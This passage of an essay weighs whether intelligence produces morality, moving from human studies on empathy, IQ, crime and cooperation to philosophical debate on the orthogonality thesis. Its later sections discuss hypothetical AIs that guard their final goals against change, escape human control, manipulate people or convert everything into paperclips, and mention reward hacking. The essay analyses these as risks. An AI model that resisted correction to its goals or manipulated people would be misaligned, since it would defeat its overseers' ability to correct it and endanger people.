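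The psychologist Daniel Batson has studied whether such helpers are concerned for the victim or only want to stop feeling upset. The experiments on rats did not settle this, because the helper had no easy way to leave. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues gave some people an easy way to leave. Female students watched another student, "Elaine", apparently receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some could leave after two of the ten rounds, while others had to watch all ten. To increase their empathy, the researchers told some students that Elaine's interests and values were very like their own.

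Among students who believed that Elaine was unlike them, 64% offered to take the shocks if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% did if they could leave. Among those who believed she was like them, 91% offered even when they could leave, so they don't seem to have been trying merely to escape an unpleasant sight. There were only 11 students in each group, but Batson went on to run many similar studies. Critics including Robert Cialdini replied that people who feel empathy may come to see part of themselves in the other person, in which case their help isn't entirely unselfish.

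Batson thinks that this concern comes from parental care, and that human parental care extends easily to people other than one's own children because it depends so much on thought. A human parent has to work out what a child needs, often before the child shows any distress. Someone who can do that for a child can also think of a stranger as a person in need of care. This route requires quite a lot of intelligence, unlike Preston's, which requires little.

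The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy gives a different explanation in *Mothers and Others* (2009). Chimpanzee mothers rarely let anyone else hold a newborn, but among hunter-gatherers, grandmothers, fathers, older children and others commonly help to carry and feed the young. Human children need more food over more years than most mothers could provide alone. Hrdy argues that our ancestors began to share child-rearing long ago. Babies who were good at winning over other carers were more likely to survive, and selection also favoured adults who responded to babies that weren't their own. On her account, people became unusually interested in each other's feelings before they had modern human brains or language.

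Feelings don't fossilise, so nobody can check this order of events directly, but comparisons between living primates give it some support. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Human Hyper-Cooperation* (2014), Judith Burkart and colleagues tested how readily 15 primate species, including humans, would provide food for others in their group without being asked. The best predictor by far was how much care infants get from individuals other than their mothers. Marmosets, small monkeys that share infant care, did well despite being much less intelligent than chimpanzees. Giving food to group members falls well short of morality, but the result suggests that intelligence isn't what makes a primate willing to help.

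### Can reasoning widen concern further?

These routes explain concern for a child in front of us or for the children of people we live with, but not for people we will never meet. Darwin thought reason could widen our concern to include them. As tribes joined to form nations, he wrote, each person would see by "the simplest reason" that they ought to extend sympathy to fellow citizens they didn't know. After that, only an artificial barrier would keep people from extending it to all nations, and eventually to animals. Darwin presented this as progress from "savages" to civilised Europeans, which reflects the prejudices of his time, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

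The philosopher Peter Singer developed the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He starts with the altruism our ancestors evolved towards relatives, those who returned favours, and members of their group. Once people could talk, they had to justify their conduct to each other. "It is good for me" doesn't persuade anyone else, so they had to appeal to something others in the group could accept. Someone who argues this way has to admit that his own interests don't matter more just because they are his. He can then notice that his group is only one among many, and ask why its interests should matter more than those of outsiders. The same question arises about other species. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further than they meant to go.

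The usual objection is that reasoning only extends a concern that is already there. Suppose someone realises that she treats her neighbours better than foreigners for no good reason. She could become consistent by treating foreigners better or by treating her neighbours worse. Most people would choose the first, presumably because they already care about their neighbours and don't want to stop. Someone who cared about nobody could be consistent from the start. She could also avoid the escalator if she were powerful enough not to need to justify herself to anyone.

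Singer can reply that people dislike inconsistency in itself, and that this can motivate them even when sympathy doesn't. That seems true of some people, but it doesn't settle which way they will resolve the inconsistency. Campaigns that widened moral concern have usually appealed to feeling as well as to reason. The emblem of the British campaign against the slave trade showed a kneeling man in chains and the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The question appeals to the reader's consistency, and also to a feeling that begins in the family and can be extended to strangers.

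### Four people beside a river

An example can separate the effects of care and intelligence. Four people each come across a stranger's baby lying on a riverbank while the water is rising, and nobody will ever find out what they do. Two are moved by other people's needs, and two are not. In each pair, one person is highly intelligent and the other can't think more than a few minutes ahead.

| | Low intellect | High intellect |
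|---|---|---|
| **Care present** | Picks up the baby, comforts it and puts it down a few metres away, where the river reaches it an hour later | Works out how far the water will rise, carries the baby to high ground and finds its parents |
| **Care absent** | Walks past without wondering what will happen | Knows that the baby will drown; the accounts differ on what follows |

The two people who care have equally good motives, but only the intelligent one saves the baby. This is the clearest sense in which intelligence adds to morality. All the accounts can accept it, but they disagree about the intelligent person who doesn't care.

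On Ayala's account, she can foresee the baby's death, compare it with the alternative and choose what to do, so she can judge that leaving the baby is wrong. He thinks people can choose whether to act on such judgements, so she might leave it anyway. But he also says that human empathy comes from intelligence. If so, someone this intelligent should feel empathy, and it is hard to see how she could be indifferent.

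Darwin describes almost exactly this person. He writes that a man is "essentially a bad man" if he has no sympathy and his social instincts do not overcome his strong bad desires when he looks back on them. Only fear of punishment and long-term self-interest then restrain him. Neither applies on the riverbank, so Darwin would expect her to walk on and feel no remorse. Hume would expect the same. On Churchland's account, she could learn every rule her society has about babies, but only as facts about what other people approve of.

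Singer's argument makes a rescue more plausible. If she is used to justifying her conduct to others, she might conclude that the baby's life matters as much as her own, and save it to be consistent. His critics would say that she has no reason to begin that argument. Those who accept the orthogonality thesis would add that she might not care, however intelligent she was.

A rescue by someone with no concern for others would therefore count against Darwin and Hume. But it would be hard to recognise one, because they could always say that the rescuer must have cared after all. To test their view fairly, we would have to measure her concern before the rescue.

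Intelligence also makes the uncaring person more dangerous. With it, someone who could otherwise do little worse than walk past the baby might work out how much the parents would pay to get it back.

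## Whether more intelligent people behave better

People differ a lot in intelligence, but nearly all have social instincts. Comparing people is therefore a better way to see what intelligence does when the instincts stay roughly the same than comparing beetles with elephants. The results depend on what researchers measure, because someone can reason well about right and wrong, or cooperate successfully, without treating people well.

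### Crime

The best evidence on conduct comes from Sweden and Finland, where for decades nearly every young man took an intelligence test for military service. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) compared the scores of 700,514 Swedish men with their convictions for violent crimes such as assault, robbery and homicide. Among the full brothers in the study, 6.6% had at least one such conviction. Those with a conviction averaged 3.9 on a nine-point scale and those without averaged 5.2, a gap of 0.72 standard deviations.

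Men with low scores may also come from more troubled homes, so the team compared brothers. In their statistical model, each extra point on the test lowers a man's underlying tendency towards violent crime by 0.19 standard deviations, but by only 0.10 when full brothers are compared. If a man has a 5% chance of a conviction, the first figure implies a 2% chance for a man who scores two points higher (about one standard deviation), and the second implies a 3% chance for a brother who scores two points higher.

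Family background therefore seems to explain part of the link, but not all of it. Errors in the test also make the link look weaker when brothers are compared, though the team calculated that the test would have to be implausibly unreliable for this to explain the whole drop. The remaining link could have other explanations. Brothers differ in impulsiveness, which might cause both low scores and violence, and less intelligent offenders may be easier to catch and convict.

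*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* examined whether the pattern holds across the whole range of scores in more than 20,000 Finnish men born in 1987. As Stewart-Williams explains in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the odds of offending between the ages of 15 and 21 fell almost steadily as scores rose, for every type of crime in the study. The pattern may not continue at the very top. Oleson and Chappell (2012) found that, among offenders with genius-level scores, those with higher scores had committed more robberies, homicides and kidnappings. Such crimes are rare, so this result probably depends on very few people.

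*People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 meta-analysis of 131 studies, which suggests that intelligence mainly reduces reactive violence. This means lashing out when frustrated or threatened, rather than planning violence to get something. Among 33,118 people, the correlations between intelligence and aggression ranged from −0.09 to −0.20, so intelligence accounted for at most 4% of the variation in aggression. The researchers think people with better verbal and problem-solving skills find it easier to settle a quarrel peacefully. If so, intelligence helps people avoid violence that they would mostly regret anyway, and the finding is little evidence about whether it makes anyone less willing to do harm on purpose.

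### Giving and voting

Avoiding prison is a low standard of good behaviour. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) linked the military test scores of 1.2 million Swedes, almost all men, to records of charitable gifts, voting and car ownership. People who scored one standard deviation higher were about 40% more likely to give to charity, 30% more likely to vote in a European election, and 14% more likely to own an eco-friendly car. These are relative increases, so if 10% of average scorers gave to charity, about 14% of the higher scorers would.

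Between twins, the figures fell to 26%, 11% and 13%, according to Elinder and Erixson's 2023 draft. The 5,890 pairs included non-identical twins, so genetic differences could still explain some of what remains. Differences in income and education explained little of it.

A single gift of 200 kronor, about $20, was enough to count as giving, and people vote and buy efficient cars for selfish reasons too. In earlier laboratory experiments, people divided money with strangers or paid into a common fund. The more intelligent people gave more in some experiments and less in others, and some experiments found no difference. Still, the Swedish records are better evidence than people's own reports of their generosity, and they suggest that more intelligent people help strangers somewhat more.

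### How foresight makes selfish people cooperate

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The row player's points come first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
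| **Cooperate** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **Defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But after each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another, so pairs played four rounds on average.

Suppose a player's partner will cooperate until the player defects, and then defect in every round after that. Cooperating throughout earns 4 × 48 = 192 points on average. Defecting in the first round earns 50 points, then 25 in each of the three further rounds, for a total of 125. A player who cares only about points and thinks past the current round should therefore cooperate.

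The partner may always defect. Against such a partner, a player who cooperates once and then defects earns 12 + 75 = 87 points, instead of the 100 from defecting from the start. Since cooperating can gain 67 points or lose 13, it is worth trying if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 13/80, or about 16%. If the chance of another round is only 50%, the possible gain falls to 21 points and the required chance of a cooperative partner rises to about 38%.

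The researchers divided students at the University of Warwick by their scores on a reasoning test, without telling them, and had each group play among themselves. The groups cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring group. The higher scorers played faster and so got more practice, but they also chose better strategies than the lower scorers after the same number of rounds. The groups were otherwise similar, though the researchers could not assign intelligence at random.

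The more intelligent students don't seem to have been nicer. Proto and colleagues asked the players whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and higher and lower scorers gave similar answers. When the chance of another round was 50%, both groups usually cooperated little. The main difference was that lower scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, giving up later points for two extra points immediately. By contrast, agreeable people cooperated more from the first round, but this difference faded.

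Intelligence can also hinder cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players each other's intelligence scores reduced cooperation, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners with lower scores.

### Moral reasoning and moral values

There is little good evidence that intelligence improves moral reasoning. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research since 1941, found contradictory results and many weak methods. Several studies compared "gifted" pupils with others without making clear what the pupils were gifted at. Academically able pupils tend to do better on a standard test of moral judgement, but ability doesn't consistently predict their scores. In one study, 129 German children aged six to eight heard stories about a child who stole sweets or refused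 to share. The children's intelligence did not correlate with their moral reasoning or with the feelings they attributed to the wrongdoer. The researchers interviewed some children at home and others at school, which may have affected the answers.

Adults show no simple pattern either. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies in which intelligence was unrelated to whether people would sacrifice one person to save several. This shows that intelligence doesn't push people towards one answer. The studies don't show whether intelligent people reason better about such dilemmas, because philosophers disagree about the right answer.

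Two studies compared people's intelligence with the values they endorsed, but neither observed how they behaved. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, asked 1,320 people how much they valued care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. More intelligent people endorsed all six slightly less strongly. But Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, reports that among over 15,000 Australians, more intelligent people were more likely to endorse benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare. Both findings could be true if intelligent people rank kindness above tradition but are less inclined to agree strongly with questionnaire statements.

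### Professors of ethics

If moral reasoning improves conduct, people who do it for a living should behave especially well. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. They could check some of the answers against direct evidence of behaviour.

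The ethicists had somewhat stricter views but behaved no better overall. About 60% of them thought it was wrong to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy, but they were not clearly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries, described in Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019), used the same approach and also found little difference in behaviour, except that ethicists reported eating less meat.

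*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) interprets these results as a challenge to the view that intellectual reasoning has much power over conduct. But people who find it hard to be good may be drawn to ethics, in which case studying it might have improved them. Reasoning may also make some people better while giving others cleverer excuses.

These surveys test whether, among clever people, those with more practice at moral reasoning behave better. Apparently they don't, which fits the distinction between knowing what is right and wanting to do it. The surveys don't test the effect of intelligence directly, since professors in different departments are probably about equally intelligent.

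### Intelligence without concern for others

Psychopathy offers a more direct test of whether intelligence brings concern for others. Psychologists often group it with narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) as the "dark triad". *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful link between intelligence and any of the three. The exception was a small negative correlation with Factor 2 psychopathy, which covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour, rather than Factor 1, which includes callousness and superficial charm. More intelligent people therefore seem to have a little more self-control, but not much more concern for others. The results varied a lot between studies, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation.

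Brain injuries can also impair moral behaviour without lowering intelligence. *Intelligence and Moral Development* cites a 1999 study of people whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Their language and intelligence were normal, but they never learned to follow moral rules, and their behaviour included shoplifting and sexual aggression. Such patients are very rare, so they support only tentative conclusions, but they suggest that normal intelligence and an ordinary upbringing are not always enough for someone to learn to behave morally.

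### What the correlations imply for other minds

The crime figures can be used to argue that intelligence and values are not independent. If they were independent, one might expect intelligent people to be as violent as anyone else, but they are much less violent, even compared with their own brothers. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that high intelligence and bad goals can go together. But anyone who expects an AI's values to have nothing to do with its capability should explain why people seem to be different.

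One explanation is that people live under laws and have reputations to protect. An intelligent man who cares only about himself can see that robbing a shop will probably end badly for him, so he may commit fewer crimes without having better values. The prisoner's dilemma experiment shows how this can happen, since players with similar motives cooperated at very different rates. An AI that nobody could punish and that didn't need anyone's future cooperation would lack this reason to behave well.

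Charitable giving is harder to explain in this way, because people aren't punished for keeping their money. The better reply is that the people in these studies already have social instincts. If someone feels sympathy for strangers, intelligence may help them see that a distant famine matters and that a donation would help. It doesn't follow that intelligence would produce sympathy in a mind that had none.

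The benefits of intelligence also seem to depend on a person's surroundings. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* studied 24,140 people in the UK and found that childhood disadvantage affected how strongly intelligence was linked to trust in others. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* reports that the link was weaker among people with disadvantaged childhoods and in poorer countries. One explanation is that intelligent people learn to trust where trust is usually rewarded. Trust isn't the same as morality, but if its link to intelligence depends on people's circumstances, we can't assume that a correlation found in Sweden would hold for a machine.

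Weak correlations also allow many exceptions. If intelligence and aggression correlate at −0.20 and both follow a bell curve, about a third of people two standard deviations above average in intelligence are more aggressive than the average person. When the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, Hermann Göring scored 138 and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had governed the occupied Netherlands, scored 141. Because men like these can run a government, they can do far more harm than an ordinary violent criminal.

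Of the four meanings of "a function of intelligence", the human evidence best supports the claim that intelligence and morality tend to go together, at least for crime and some kinds of helping. It counts heavily against the claim that intelligence guarantees morality, although a defender can still say that no human is intelligent enough for the guarantee to hold. It gives little support to the claim that morality requires high intelligence, since even most men with the lowest scores had no violent conviction. It fits well with the claim that intelligence produces morality only when combined with social instincts, but these studies can't properly test that claim because almost everyone in them had both.

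## Whether reasoning alone would give an AI moral goals

Unlike the people in these studies, an AI might have no social instincts. Philosophers have therefore imagined an AI that reasons far better than any person but starts with a goal that has nothing to do with morality, and they disagree about whether reasoning would lead it to a better goal.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He meant that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant agent could, for example, have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

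He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong excludes such cases in his version, which is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is simple enough to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. For agents that people could build, he defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

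One of his arguments starts from an imagined AI that only answers questions, but does so extremely well. Someone could connect it to a much simpler program that queries it for the action that would produce the most paperclips, then takes that action. Together they would be a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to make paperclips. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain why this couldn't work. Every intelligent agent must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if that ability worked only for good goals.

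The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how likely bad goals are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from the claim that an intelligent AI could have bad goals to the claim that it probably will, or even that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. In the essay's own small poll, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between the two. The essay gives several reasons to expect a relationship, most importantly that nearly all developers want AI whose goals are compatible with human life and may mostly succeed in building it.

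Bostrom was less hopeful, and thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any human) that valued only the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. But he was writing before engineers trained large language models on human writing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that such models consistently show a high level of moral understanding, but accepts that their goals may go wrong to some degree in unfamiliar situations.

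### Hume and Kant on where goals come from

Hume denied that reason alone can make us want anything. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, presents the argument for this view as a dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have fallen short of some other standard, and meeting that standard was already its real final goal. If it changes its goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary. In neither case has reasoning given it a new final goal.

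Kant, by contrast, thought that a more rational being would see more clearly what is right and be more motivated to do it, according to *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021). His test for a principle is whether someone could want everybody to act on it. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would lend on a promise.

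The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected to Korsgaard's modern version of this view by arguing that a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible could be perfectly coherent. Such a man might be delighted if everyone followed his example. If an AI's only goal were paperclips, it would presumably also favor everyone else making them, so consistency alone doesn't seem to rule out either goal.

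The orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about motivation. Bostrom points out that a moral belief might motivate an agent by itself and still be outweighed by a stronger desire. An agent might also be very intelligent without ever acquiring the belief, or work so differently from us that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, because the man may be excellent at planning. Kant could therefore be right about fully rational beings even if an AI that is only very good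 at planning remains indifferent to morality.

### An AI that learns its goal is wrong

Suppose an AI's only final goal is that there should be as many paperclips as possible, and it expects to make 100 billion over the next century. It then studies ethics and concludes, correctly, that it ought to save lives instead. If it made this its goal, it would save a million people but make only 2 billion paperclips, because people don't need many.

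| | Paperclips made | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the present goal** | 100 billion | 0 |
| **Change the goal to saving lives** | 2 billion | 1 million |

The AI hasn't changed its goal yet, so it chooses between these futures by counting paperclips, and keeping the goal produces 98 billion more. The million lives add nothing to the score. Becoming more certain about ethics wouldn't change the result, and greater intelligence would only help the AI estimate the numbers more accurately.

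Häggström (2021) explains the mechanism in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason to keep that desire, because without it he might join the other side.

An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will change that goal if doing so leads to more paperclips. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the other AI will make and look after 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, a million times as many as the first AI expected to make.

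If *p* is the chance that the other AI means what it says, obeying is worth about *p* × 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Refusing is worth (1 − *p*) × 10<sup>11</sup>, since the first AI can carry on as before if the other is bluffing. Obeying is better if *p* is above about one in a million. The first AI would end up caring about ecosystems, but it would, for the same reason, have obeyed a demand to hate them.

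Bostrom describes other exceptions, in which an agent already wants to become compassionate or changes its goals to please or reassure others. Similarly, people who aren't fond of children sometimes decide to have a child they expect to love for its own sake. He suggests that they may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or to experience being a parent.

#### What the argument assumes

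The example assumes that the AI has a single stable final goal, judges everything by that goal, including changes to itself, and controls whether the goal changes. People often don't fit this description. When Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value company more than money, we think he has gained a better goal, not just a better way to reach his old one. Häggström suggests that people may have no clear final goals, which would make them easier to influence. An AI with vague or conflicting goals might be open to persuasion too.

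Dung gives two replies to the objection that people revise their goals. First, an AI's final goal may be more like our need for food and air, which nobody reasons themselves out of. Second, reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some results and not others, and engineers can train a system to become very good at earning almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce a system that can do a wide range of difficult tasks in the real world. If only some rewards can, then high capability would limit which goals an AI could have.

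*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a different objection. Suppose the AI abandons its goal at noon. Before noon it does all it can to make paperclips, and after noon it no longer wants them. It never has a goal while failing to take the necessary means to it, so it has not been instrumentally irrational.

This is a good reason not to assume that rationality requires stable goals. But an AI that chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips still won't choose to drop that goal, because keeping it leads to more paperclips. If an AI dropped its goal for no reason, it would be as likely to adopt the goal of making staples as to adopt moral goals.

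### Four premises for "smarter, therefore moral"

Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular. It assumes that an AI can have a final goal that moral knowledge would not disturb, which is what his opponents deny. For them to be right that a highly intelligent AI would be moral, and for this to keep people safe, four things would have to be true:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
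2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. It would then act on them.
4. This would be good for humans.

He calls the first three together the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Moral realists accept the first premise. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% rejected it or leaned against it. Parfit's example makes the view attractive, because it seems true that agony on a Tuesday is as bad as agony on a Wednesday, whatever the man prefers. Realists think it is just as true that suffering matters more than paperclips.

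#### Would an intelligent mind find the moral truths?

Some realists compare moral truths to mathematical ones, which people discover by reasoning rather than observation. An AI able to take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics. If it can reason its way to truths about abstract things, they argue, it should be able to discover moral truths too. They also point out that natural selection shaped human minds for reproduction, yet people still worked out that it makes no sense to disregard pain just because it falls on a Tuesday.

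But mistakes in mathematics are easier to catch than mistakes in ethics, because they usually lead to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a bridge collapsing. The coherent Caligula doesn't contradict himself, and an AI with false beliefs about ethics can make just as many paperclips as one with true beliefs. Two consistent thinkers who started from different moral assumptions might therefore never agree. A capable AI would probably learn what people believe about right and wrong, since this helps to predict what they will do, but that is knowledge of morality only in the descriptive sense.

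#### Would it act on them?

The third premise depends on something like motivational internalism. In the same survey, 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not make an AI safe. A strong internalist can accept that a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics, say that killing is wrong, and then turn everyone into paperclips without hesitating. She can say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, because a judgement that doesn't motivate isn't a real moral judgement. The problem is then with the second premise instead of the third, because the AI has not fully grasped the moral truth and we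 have no guarantee that more intelligence would make it do so.

Some realists reply that anyone who has been in agony can see that agony is worth preventing. That may be true of one's own agony, but torturers know what pain is like and still inflict it on others. The argument also may not apply to an AI, which might never feel pain.

#### Would the moral truths favour humans?

Suppose pleasure is the only good and morality requires as much of it as possible. A perfectly moral AI might then rearrange all matter into whatever form feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be the best form. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies are used to maximize pleasure. People might be able to impose this compromise on an AI they had designed, but an AI that acted strictly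 on the theory would convert the Milky Way too.

Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't advocate this view. People who hope that intelligence will make AI safe are surely hoping that humanity survives, even though one could say that we shouldn't resist extinction if the true morality requires it.

Even if each of the four premises had a 70% chance of being true, and these chances were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. The chances are probably not independent. Dung notes that moral realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so accepting the first premise tends to go with rejecting the third. A highly intelligent AI might still turn out to be moral for these reasons, but relying on that would be reckless.

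### Would a general intelligence question its own goal?

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that a superintelligent AI would be beyond human control, which they say would require general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities at a higher level. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. People, who have general intelligence, sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

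Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Those who fear AI suppose that such a program could realise that it might win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. To realise either, it would have to think about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do this could never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

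Häggström replies that the program could consider this thought but might not accept it. Greater intelligence lets a mind consider more claims, but also makes it better at rejecting false ones, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins", sparing people is not better than killing them when the number of wins is the same. If it means morally better, the program may agree that sparing people is better and not care. Dung similarly argues that the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to be the best moral philosopher in the world, because the thesis is about a system's goals, not how well it reasons.

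These replies seem right. Müller and Cannon have a good case that any system clever enough to threaten humanity could also think about ethics. But they need another reason to believe that thinking about ethics would change what the system wants, and the chess example doesn't provide one. The adult lets the child win because he already cares whether the child has fun. If he cared only about winning, thinking beyond the game would only show him new ways to win.

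Dung also discusses a more modest claim by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other. If so, an AI with high general intelligence would normally have moral abilities too, and engineers could not easily remove them without damaging its other abilities. Railton's claim is about what is likely, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. But an AI could have moral abilities and use them only to predict and manipulate people.

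Dung describes a historical example that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes as a sign that intellect helps people see what is wrong. Very few of the great scientists of the time supported the Nazis, and most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria. But the Nazis drove many of them out for being Jewish, and those scientists hardly needed exceptional intelligence to oppose the regime. The scientists also had ordinary human sympathies, so the example fits Darwin's view that conscience needs both social instincts and intellect.

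### Goals that an AI has to interpret

Petersen starts from assumptions that Bostrom accepts and tries to show that they make a moral AI more likely than Bostrom thinks. He first points out that most goals are vague. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible would need to know whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they snap when used. It would also need to know whether paperclips still count once it has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more paperclips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the AI has to work out for itself what its final goal is.

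Hume's dilemma seems to make this impossible, since the AI would need some further goal to judge by. Petersen answers that the AI can aim for coherence by finding the version of its goal that best fits everything else it believes and wants. He thinks coherence is a real standard but too formal to count as a goal itself.

He then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman, Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

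An AI can copy itself or hand its work over to a new system, so it has no clear boundary between its future self and its descendants. Petersen thinks it will also see itself as the descendant of its designers, and will try to find out what they wanted. Designers who asked for paperclips presumably wanted ones that someone could use, which requires keeping people alive. The designers inherited their own aims from others, so the AI has no obvious place to stop tracing aims back. It ends up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

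The early steps are persuasive, and an AI that tried to work out what people meant by their instructions would be much safer than one that took them literally. The step back to the designers is the weakest, because learning where our desires came from doesn't commit us to the process that produced them. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave offspring, and many use contraception anyway. An AI could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips and still decide the question of staples in whatever way was most convenient.

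Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also admits that his argument may not apply to simple goals. If engineers specified a paperclip's alloy, shape and size precisely enough, the AI would have nothing left to interpret, and he thinks we could then be in serious trouble.

### Does intelligence need values to work at all?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a mind without values could not tell what is relevant, and so could not be intelligent in the real world. This gives some support to Morari's view that an AI could not function well without ethical understanding.

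Heylighen's argument relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which of countless facts and possibilities to think about when no computer could check them all. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen assumes a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of moves, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible forms.

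An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have an even harder task. It would have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and endless other things, as well as how its solutions affect each other. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites but introduces rust.

Animals avoid this problem because evolution has given them preferences that direct their attention. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out whether it is poisonous. Heylighen thinks language models have a similar shortcut because they have absorbed human values along with human knowledge. When someone asks a model to design a system to maximise paperclip production, it considers steps that people would find sensible. It would not suggest using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality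 thesis does not apply to language models.

#### Some values, but not necessarily moral ones

Heylighen defines values as "systematic preferences", which need not be moral. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, because they estimate which positions are promising. A preference for strong positions is a value in his sense, but it has nothing to do with kindness. The frame problem therefore shows that an intelligent agent needs some values, but not which ones.

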